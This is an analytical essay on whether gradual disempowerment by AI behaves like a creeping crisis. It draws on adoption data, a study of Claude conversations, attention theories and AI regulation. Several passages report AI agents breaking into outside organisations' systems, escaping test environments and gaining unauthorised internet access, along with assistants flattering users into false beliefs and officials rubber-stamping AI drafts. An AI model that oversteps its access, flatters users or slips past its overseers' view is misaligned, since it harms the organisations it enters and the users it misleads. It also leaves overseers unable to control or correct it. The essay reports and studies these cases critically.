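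Music offers unusually clear figures on the share of culture that AI produces. In November 2025 the French streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, over a third of everything uploaded. Those tracks accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening. Measures of what AI produces and what people consume can therefore give opposite impressions. Consumption matters more for influence, because a song that nobody listens to does not shape anyone's taste.

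Consumption is also hard to interpret, because people may choose AI music knowingly and enjoy it. If network effects are at work, people should be losing alternatives to AI, but stream counts don't measure how hard it is for a listener to avoid it. A useful sign would be a school, club or public service that no longer lets people take part without AI.

Deezer's figures also leave out the more personal part of the mechanism, in which AI takes over the role of friend or adviser. The evidence on this part is much better, although it covers only one company's product.

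### What people hand over in conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of how using an AI assistant might disempower people. Two of the four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

The paper is about "situational disempowerment", which is narrower than a loss of influence over society. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking economic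 needs above nature when she otherwise would not. Or she might understand the facts and want to protect the forest, but submit an AI-drafted public comment that misstates her position.

The researchers could rarely tell from a conversation what a person truly valued or what they did afterwards. So they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, and separately looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user returning to say "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had written. One of Anthropic's smaller models discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from none to severe. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations.

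| Type | What happens in severe cases | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or presents invented information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions, in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

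These rates are small, but the researchers say that assistants operate on a huge scale. By their estimate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion potential. Severe user vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis, was more common. The researchers treat it as a factor that makes disempowerment more likely rather than as an instance of it, and it appeared in about one conversation in 300.

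Disempowerment potential appeared mostly in personal conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, against under 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. This makes the study harder to connect to gradual disempowerment, because the economic mechanism concerns work, and this kind of disempowerment was rare at work, or at least in programming.

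Users mostly asked for the responses that risked distorting their beliefs or actions. In cases of reality distortion, the most common pattern was that Claude flattered a belief, often about what someone else was thinking, and the user built on the reply. In cases of action distortion, people asked what to say to a partner or an employer and accepted complete scripts, and few pushed back. The moderate and severe cases the researchers examined included about 13,200 conversations with action distortion potential, compared with about 7,900 for value judgements and 7,200 for reality. People therefore handed over their decisions more often than Claude misled them, and handing over decisions is also closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

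The trend is harder to interpret than the rates. Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. It rose partly because people talked more about personal subjects, but it also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over months. The mix of users who gave ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer and fell by the end of the year.

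Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than the average conversation. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of regret, for example after sending messages that Claude had scripted, but users who had adopted false beliefs remained pleased. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could unintentionally encourage this behaviour. The researchers tested this with 360 artificial prompts and the kind of scoring model that Anthropic uses in training. Choosing the replies that the scoring model preferred barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so any such training pressure did little harm in this test, but it did not correct the problem either.

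The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. It covers one assistant, and other companies' assistants attract different users and behave differently. It examines each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a person becomes more dependent over months. The rating software also made mistakes, such as flagging people who ordered Claude to call them "Master" as having submitted to Claude. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because software that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases.

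A more basic limit is that situational and gradual disempowerment can each occur without the other. A citizen who understood politics perfectly and voted according to her values would be situationally empowered, even under a government that no longer needed to listen to anyone. Sharma and colleagues also do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. By that standard, a generation that lost the ability to run a hospital without AI might not count as disempowered.

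They still suggest a connection. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will outcompete people who work alone. If those teams work faster but their work reflects their members' values less well, the economy and culture can drift away from human values while people still hold every job. This is plausible, but the study does not measure it. It does establish that some people hand over personal decisions to AI, and that many of them like it.

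### Taxpayers and officials

If states come to depend less on their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the change should show in who pays taxes and who staffs the government. They also expect governments to want AI officials because they cost less than human ones, apply rules more consistently, and never take bribes, build their own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

The evidence on taxes points against any present erosion. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax only about a tenth. Some of the income tax falls on investment gains, including gains on the shares of AI companies, so the government depends on workers a little less than these figures suggest. But the US government, which has more of the AI industry to tax than any other, still gets its revenue mainly from what people earn.

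Staff numbers are a poor indicator of how much influence people have lost to AI. The US federal government lost roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce in 2025, but the main cause was the Trump administration's drive to shrink it, largely by paying people to resign. A ministry could also keep all its officials but have them approve whatever an AI system recommended, in which case their influence would disappear without any change in headcount.

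The evidence on lawmaking is only anecdotal. Sharma and colleagues mention signs that members of the British House of Commons use AI to help write speeches. In September 2025 the Albanian government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement, though it is unclear from the title who makes the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation, AI's role in drafting laws, and whether elections still change policy. Complexity would need a careful comparison with the past, because laws were long and obscure well before AI. Comparable figures on the other two do not seem to exist.

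The result under the rule on time and space is therefore undetermined. The use of AI is plainly spreading, in several countries and in all three systems. But the economic indicator that has clearly fallen began falling before AI could have caused it, the evidence on culture shows delegation but not lost influence, and the state depends on its taxpayers as much as ever. The conclusion that influence is holding steady, which would fail the rule, is no better supported, because a government that barely measures delegation would not notice its early effects. Boin and colleagues warn that without attention from policymakers, and hence without measurements, a creeping crisis can go undetected for a long time. That possibility is a reason to keep the question open, but missing evidence does not satisfy the rule.

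### Is it slow enough to creep?

The label "creeping" might instead be wrong because AI is moving too fast. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time.

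Firms' use of AI has grown far more slowly than the length of task AI can manage. The Census figure rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, during which task length would have quadrupled even at the slower rate. If the Census figure kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would not reach half of American firms until early 2031. Adoption seldom follows a straight line and may well accelerate, but for now it takes years.

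Gradual disempowerment should be measured by how fast people adopt AI, because they lose influence when they hand over a task, not when a laboratory shows that they could. By that measure it easily fits the definition of a creeping crisis, which Boin and colleagues say can go unrecognised for "months, years". They also expect small bursts of acceleration, and the jump in Anthropic's own figure could be one. Their main example, Covid-19, took only about three months to go from the first reported cases to lockdowns across Europe.

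That example also shows how little the requirement excludes. If a three-month process and a century of carbon emissions can both count as creeping, so can almost any process that isn't sudden. A better question is whether the process leaves authorities enough time to act. Boin and colleagues regard time to act as the one advantage of a creeping crisis, but it helps only if a government can recognise the threat and pass laws before the situation changes again.

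The gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for makes it harder to judge whether human influence is eroding. The gap could be a build-up of the kind crisis researchers call incubation. In that case, firms are holding back because they lack trust, staff or permission, and once one firm overcomes these obstacles, competition will force the others to follow quickly, with more capable systems than the first firm had. But the gap could also mean that AI is less useful in ordinary workplaces than in tests, and that nothing is building up. Adoption data cannot yet show which explanation is right.

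Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which people's pay would not reveal the build-up. Wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more productive at those that remain, and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. According to The Tribune, American hourly pay after inflation rose by 1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the workers' share of output was at or near its lowest on record. These figures are compatible with the early stage of the model, but equally with another ordinary year in a decline in the workers' share that began a quarter of a century ago. If the model is right, wages will not show which of the two it was until there is little time left to respond.

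## Whether incidents draw attention that then fades

Wages may give little warning of a gradual loss of influence, but incidents could give some. By definition, a creeping crisis has precursor events and attracts varying attention. These two criteria are worth testing together because slow threats mostly get attention when something goes wrong, and lose it once officials have dealt with the immediate damage. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) repeatedly entered other organisations' computers without permission, and months of public alarm followed. But these incidents may be precursors of a different danger from gradual disempowerment, and most of the alarm may have been about that danger.

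### Three theories of attention

Boin and colleagues use three theories to explain why people notice some threats and ignore others. All three start from the observation that citizens, journalists and politicians can deal with only a few problems at a time, and that a problem's seriousness has little influence on which ones they choose. People worry about UFOs without evidence and ignore dangers that experts have thoroughly documented.

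Anthony Downs divided his issue-attention cycle into five stages. At first only experts and campaigners care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that a determined effort would solve it. Next they discover how much they would have to spend or give up to solve it, and often that many of them benefit from its cause. Interest declines as people become bored or discouraged and a newer problem draws their attention. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began, because the agencies that governments set up during the alarm keep working. Downs thought problems were likely to go through this cycle if they directly hurt only a minority, if the majority or a powerful minority benefited from their cause, and if they were not exciting enough to hold an audience. The gradual delegation of work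 to AI fits this description well.

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished the problems that people worry about, the proposals that policy specialists have ready, and what politicians are willing to decide. These usually develop separately, so the public can worry for years about a problem that no politician wants to deal with. A focusing event briefly draws everybody's attention to one problem and gives people with a prepared proposal a chance to get it adopted. Dutch experts, for example, had warned for years about organised crime, but politicians made it a priority only after the lawyer Derk Wiersum was murdered outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, warns that such opportunities end when attention shifts, established interests recover or a new crisis arrives.

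Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, writing in 1993, paid more attention to who benefits when an issue gets little public attention. In their theory, established institutions keep an issue in the hands of insiders, and the people who lose out try to change the issue's image or take it to a different venue, such as a court or another committee. American opponents of nuclear power did both. They persuaded people to see nuclear power as dangerous instead of modern, and took their case to state regulators and the courts. In this theory, attention can accumulate until it passes a tipping point and the old policy gives way quickly.

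If Downs is right, the alarm of 2026 about AI should subside whether or not anybody solves the problem. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, each incident may add to the pressure until it produces a lasting demand for immediate action, and the threat would then no longer be a creeping crisis. In Kingdon's theory, much depends on whether somebody has a proposal ready, and it is easier to prepare one for an AI agent that breaks into a computer system than for a society that has come to rely on AI.

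### Which danger the incidents point to

An incident foreshadows a threat only if both have the same cause. One way to check this for gradual disempowerment is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if every AI system had done what its owner wanted. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without any AI system disobeying its owner, so an incident that mainly involves disobedience is weak evidence for it.

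The best-known incidents of 2026 were cases of disobedience. In July, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The research organisation METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Another case involved a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

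These incidents foreshadow worse break-ins, and perhaps a sudden takeover. They differ from a gradual loss of control because nobody at Hugging Face had handed its work over to OpenAI's agents, nobody wanted the result, and the victims could complain and have the intrusion stopped. But the delay in discovering what the agents had done does bear on gradual loss. By OpenAI's account, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April. Companies that take days or months to find out what their agents have done have already given up some oversight of their own work, even if unintentionally.

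Other incidents involve criminals or terrorists. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported that four popular chatbots had given its testers information that could help someone plan an attack. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), the report led Senator Maggie Hassan to plan hearings. Such misuse would be just as dangerous if people made every important decision themselves.

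Automated welfare decisions are better candidates. The Dutch tax authority used software to assess which applicants for childcare benefits might be committing fraud, and the software treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. According to *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), officials could in principle review any file, but once the software had classified a family as high risk, they presumed the family was guilty and went on to enforcement and debt collection. Parents found it almost impossible to overturn the classification. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

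Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, similarly left welfare recipients to disprove debts that an automated system had calculated. Many of the debts did not exist, and the scheme made unlawful claims against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission condemned it in 2023.

In both countries the software found suspected overpayments quickly and cheaply, roughly as the government wanted. The harm came from the government's reliance on the result and the weak position of the people affected. The Dutch case therefore meets the rule for precursor events. Robodebt meets it only if a simple formula counts as AI, because the system mostly worked by averaging people's annual income.

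But the Dutch scandal had other causes besides software. The law at the time could make parents repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake, and politicians had demanded harsh action against fraud. Without the software, the department might still have ruined many of the same families, but more slowly. Misplaced trust in computers is also an old problem. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on faulty accounting software. Journalists and campaigners exposed the errors over many years, and the High Court confirmed them in 2019, but Parliament quashed the convictions as a group only after a television drama made the scandal famous in January 2024. AI could make officials' deference to computers worse by extending it to decisions that used to need a person's judgement.

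The protests over GPT-4o are harder to classify. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The users had given a personal role to a product they did not control, which resembles the cultural mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. But they also contested the model's removal, and for a while they succeeded.

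The episode may matter more as a sign that harmful systems can be hard to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might disempower them. If people are fond of an AI system that distorts their judgement, a company that tries to remove it will face protests from the people the system has harmed. This is an inference from one episode, though, and few of the protesters would agree that the model had harmed them.

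Two incidents from 2026 are less dramatic but closer to a gradual loss of control. Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*, a Swedish summary of reporting by Politico, describes how congressional staff and outside organisations increasingly ask chatbots to write bills. The lawyers who prepare legislation for the House of Representatives often spend longer fixing these drafts than they would spend writing their own. In June one member's office published a summary that still contained the words "Claude responded:". Total requests to the lawyers' office rose by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but this figure does not show how many drafts came from AI.

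This is a delegation of lawmaking, which Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track. So far it is only a weak precursor to loss of control, because the lawyers notice and correct the errors. If their office were pressured into accepting the drafts unchanged, or the drafts became good enough that nobody checked them closely, embarrassing incidents would become rarer even as loss of control increased.

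The other incident concerns schools. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists a letter of 30 November in which 37 House Democrats asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google. According to the lawmakers, Google planned to cut off its search engine for schools that disabled AI for their students. If so, schools could no longer refuse AI without also losing Google's search engine, the kind of pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect from network effects. The lawmakers, however, object to the plan as a possible violation of competition and child privacy law.

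The precursor criterion is therefore met, but only narrowly. The main evidence is one Dutch scandal that became public before chatbots were common. The incidents from 2025 and 2026 either concern something else or are too ambiguous to count.

### Attention from July to December 2026

Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories or parliamentary mentions for these months, so the evidence of how attention changed has to come from hearings, polls and reports of what led the news. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped their test environments, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that month, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026)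 described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training.

Public attention rose most sharply in September, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to NPR's account, summarised in Newsroom America's *NPR Reports AI Safety Debate Becomes Political Flashpoint Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), the debate gained momentum when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the biggest AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Other employees said publicly that they shared his fears, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, endorsed a slowdown. On 14 September the debate led the evening news on the main American networks, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Bonilla writes for a conservative media monitor and considered much of the coverage hysterical.

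Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. By then President Trump had dismissed the warnings about human extinction as a "HOAX". Late in September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI, which Altman declined to attend. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that the chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, used the hearing to call for new rules, against the position of the White House and much of his own party.

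Political attention then moved elsewhere. Congress was about to break for the November elections, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) described a weak measure on the cost of electricity for AI as the only one Congress could plausibly pass before then. OpenAI resumed its training on 1 October after strengthening its security. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards.

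In November voters and politicians paid a lot of attention to AI, but much of it was not about runaway agents. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that voters sided with opponents of data centres on 44 of the 45 data-centre ballot questions with complete counts. Those opponents had campaigned mostly on noise, electricity bills and the environment. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scandal led members of both parties to demand tighter controls on chip exports.

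AI safety experts became more worried over the same weeks. On 5 November METR published a report concluding that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mainly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report came out while election news dominated the headlines. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic withheld the most important data as commercially sensitive. Some prominent researchers now feared a disaster within a year, though most of their colleagues still thought any such danger was a few years away.

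By early December, attention to AI had not clearly faded. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a new campaign, with a budget of more than $1 million, to halt development of the most advanced models, and a call by Senator Bernie Sanders to treat AI as a national emergency. Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, were preparing bills and investigations. But five months is too short to test Downs's theory.

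The focus of attention changed more than the amount. It moved from break-ins by AI agents to human extinction, then to data centres and Chinese espionage. The lasting effect of attention may also depend on who handles the issue in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this, because a new committee is a new venue, and the people who control the existing venues stand to lose from it.

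### What people were worried about

Polls in 2026 show widespread concern about AI, but their questions differed. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) presents a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about human survival. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) covers a Russian survey.

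| Poll | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman University, US | April | Fear that AI will harm the political process | 51.9% afraid or very afraid |
| Chapman University, US | April | Fear that AI will harm the economy | 49.7% afraid or very afraid |
| AP-NORC, US | September | Speed of AI development | 64% think it too fast |
| AP-NORC, US | September | Government should ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% think this extremely or very important |
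| Quinnipiac, US | Published 30 September | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Naked Science and Russian Field, Russia | 3–6 November | Fears that AI could escape human control | 59% think them justified |

These questions all differ, so the table cannot show whether concern rose or fell. Only the Chapman survey preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Its question about AI harming the political process is the closest to gradual disempowerment, and that fear ranked third in the survey, behind corrupt officials and a new world war. So Americans did not need an incident with agents to worry about AI and politics. But respondents with this fear may be thinking of faked videos that people use against one another at election time, not of a government that no longer needs its citizens.

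The survey also suggests that this worry could fade even if the threat doesn't change. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 46 per cent feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. If using AI makes people less afraid of it, concern will decline as adoption spreads, which is when gradual disempowerment would be advancing. But the correlation may instead arise because people who fear AI avoid it.

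The AP-NORC result on human control is less informative than it looks, because the question included no tradeoff. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project did include one, and according to Newsroom America, four in five Americans still wanted the government to put safety and data security first, even if this slowed AI down. But most people would hardly notice a slower AI industry. Nobody asked whether they would accept higher prices or longer hospital waits to keep people in charge.

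Politicians have been clearer about what they fear. The Associated Press lists proposals for independent evaluation of the most advanced models, compulsory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Most of these proposals address a powerful system that escapes its makers. A kill switch would do little for a ministry whose staff could no longer do the work without the system. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), includes workers' welfare and civil rights, which are closer to gradual loss, but lists them as separate topics with their own bills.

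Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, complains that the September coverage promoted an implausible doomsday and neglected the harm that hasty adoption of AI could do. He has little patience with warnings about superintelligence, but someone worried about gradual disempowerment could make the same complaint. Stories about machines killing everybody leave less room for stories about benefit claimants who cannot get a decision explained.

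Attention to AI therefore varied a great deal, both over time and between experts, voters and politicians. Under the rules, however, attention to the loss of human influence has to vary, and that result is undetermined because the polls do not separate this worry from fears of rogue agents, job losses and misuse. People also easily confuse a gradual loss of control with a sudden takeover. The METR report on Anthropic described people handing more of their research to AI, which is how a gradual loss might begin, but the most alarmed readers took it as a warning of a sudden takeover.

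### Failures that nobody sees

All three theories of attention assume that something noticeable happens. Niu argues that when governments use AI to process information, failures may become less visible without becoming less common. Niu starts from Chinese imperial history, in which an emperor had the formal right to decide but could not read every report from a vast territory. The officials who handled the information could therefore acquire much of the real power without challenging his throne.

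Niu describes three ways this happened. Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse, then punished the officials who contradicted him. After that, nobody dared to report the truth. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gained the power to decide which ones he saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a draft reply to each report, and it was easier for the emperor to approve the draft than to write his own.

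AI can do something similar in a modern office. A model trained to please users may give a minister the answers the minister wants to hear. Search software selects which documents a decision-maker sees, and the rest go unseen. Approving a fluent draft is quicker than checking it. In each case the official still signs, but has less and less influence over what is approved. Niu calls this the chancellor trap. It can happen without any AI resisting human control, and officials accept it willingly because they have too much to read.

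The theory depends on what political scientists call fire-alarm oversight, in which a parliament relies on complaints from the people affected instead of inspecting every decision. If software resolves, deflects or delays those complaints, the parliament doesn't hear them and assumes that all is well.

To test this, Niu used 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, each covering one country in one year. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, contained any incident from that country in that year. The main explanatory variable was a United Nations index of how extensive and sophisticated a government's online services are. The analysis compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a general trend.

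When a country's online services improved, the database became less likely to contain an incident from it. The probability fell by about 10 percentage points for each rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1. This estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weaker than the usual 5 per cent standard. A second method met that standard but could use only six countries and 48 observations, because the others had incidents either every year or never.

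This is thin evidence, and Niu presents it as a check on whether the idea is plausible. The index measures online government services, not the use of AI in administration. The database also includes many failures by private companies, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and it is hard to see why a better government website would hide those. Niu also found no clear relationship between online services and the number of recorded incidents per head. Niu says this analysis covers cases where an incident had been recorded, but it has the same 80 observations as the full sample, so it appears to include years without any. If so, better online services were not clearly linked to fewer recorded incidents overall, which fits poorly with the idea that they keep failures out of sight.

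A deeper difficulty, which Niu concedes, is that preventing failures and concealing them both give a government a clean record. The Dutch and Australian scandals show that a highly digitised administration can do harm for years before the public understands it. But these scandals are known only because they eventually surfaced, so they are no guide to how many others remain hidden. Governments that kept paper records also hid their mistakes, and Niu does not compare how long those took to come out.

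The mechanism is still plausible, and the incidents already described fit a simple version of it, in which failures come to light quickly when the people they affect have the means and a reason to check. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion because it had staff to look for one. Congress has lawyers who read draft bills closely. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Niu discusses, an American lawyer cited precedents in a brief that ChatGPT had invented, and the airline's lawyers soon found that they did not exist. A parent who receives a demand for repayment has no such help. The incidents most relevant to gradual disempowerment may therefore be the least likely to become news.

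If Niu is right, gradual disempowerment could produce few precursor events and attract little attention, so an absence of incidents would not be very reassuring. But the argument can be abused, because someone who treats that absence as proof of hidden failure can never be proved wrong. To test it fairly without waiting for complaints, auditors could have people independently decide a random sample of the cases that software has decided, then compare the results. Niu also wants systems to record which documents they left out, so that reviewers can look for patterns. If such audits repeatedly found few errors in highly digitised administrations, the lack of incidents would reflect good government. But the audits would need officials who can still judge a case without the software, and after relying on it for long enough, a government may no longer employ any.

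## Whether regulation is partial and scattered

Governments have acted on AI. American states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a trade association's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act has more than a hundred articles. But the last criterion for a creeping crisis depends on what the measures do about the threat. By that criterion, the response is insufficient if no authority is responsible for the underlying cause or if the measures miss their own stated aims.

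The underlying cause of gradual disempowerment is that people hand over work and decisions to AI until institutions can run without them. A law addresses this cause if it slows the handover or keeps people able to overrule AI decisions. Many AI laws do neither because legislators wrote them to address other dangers.

### Keeping a person in the decision

The most relevant part of the AI Act covers AI systems that can change the course of somebody's life, which the Act calls high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the areas, which include recruitment, credit, education, policing, migration and the courts. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Before using one, public bodies and some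 private firms must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator.

A person's token signature does not take a system out of this category. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance considers how much the system actually influences the decision, even if a person formally makes it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

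The Act's exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that is on the market before the deadline comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that installs job-applicant screening software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the new oversight duties, which gives firms a reason to buy early. Systems for public authorities do not get this lasting exemption.

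In the meantime, the General Data Protection Regulation gives Europeans the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

California has applied the same idea to dismissals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system's output. If they rely mainly on that output, a person must corroborate it with other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* adds that the employer can't use output the reviewer can't corroborate.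 This directly addresses the problem Niu describes, in which officials approve a machine's draft because checking it takes longer. The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, said in a California State Senate press release that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", which is close to what people who worry about gradual disempowerment want.

The law is much narrower than that aim. It covers discipline and dismissal, whereas a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and work assignments. The penalty is $500 per violation, though CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement. Trade unions can waive the law in some collective agreements, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists an exception for certain defence and aviation work.

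More importantly, the law doesn't stop employers from replacing workers with software. An employer needs supporting evidence to dismiss one clerk on a computer's advice, but not to automate the whole clerical department. Under a companion law, SB 951, from January 2027 an employer whose mass layoff results mainly from automation must state how many people are affected, in which occupations, and which of their tasks the technology will do. The state will publish summaries. These disclosures won't prevent any layoffs, but unlike the labour share, they will link particular job losses to automation.

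Other governments have moved in the opposite direction. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but replaced it in May 2026 with one based on notices, after Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy organisation's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

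Britain has no general AI law and leaves the subject to existing regulators. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, write that the government had promised AI regulation but concentrated on attracting American investment. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had also relaxed Britain's version of the European rule on automated decisions. It lets an organisation use software alone to make most significant decisions if the organisation informs the people affected and lets them obtain a human review. Individuals must then notice mistakes and complain, which many of the Dutch parents and Australian welfare recipients found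 very hard.

### Rules for the companies that build the models

Different rules apply to the makers of the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the year's break-ins by AI agents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

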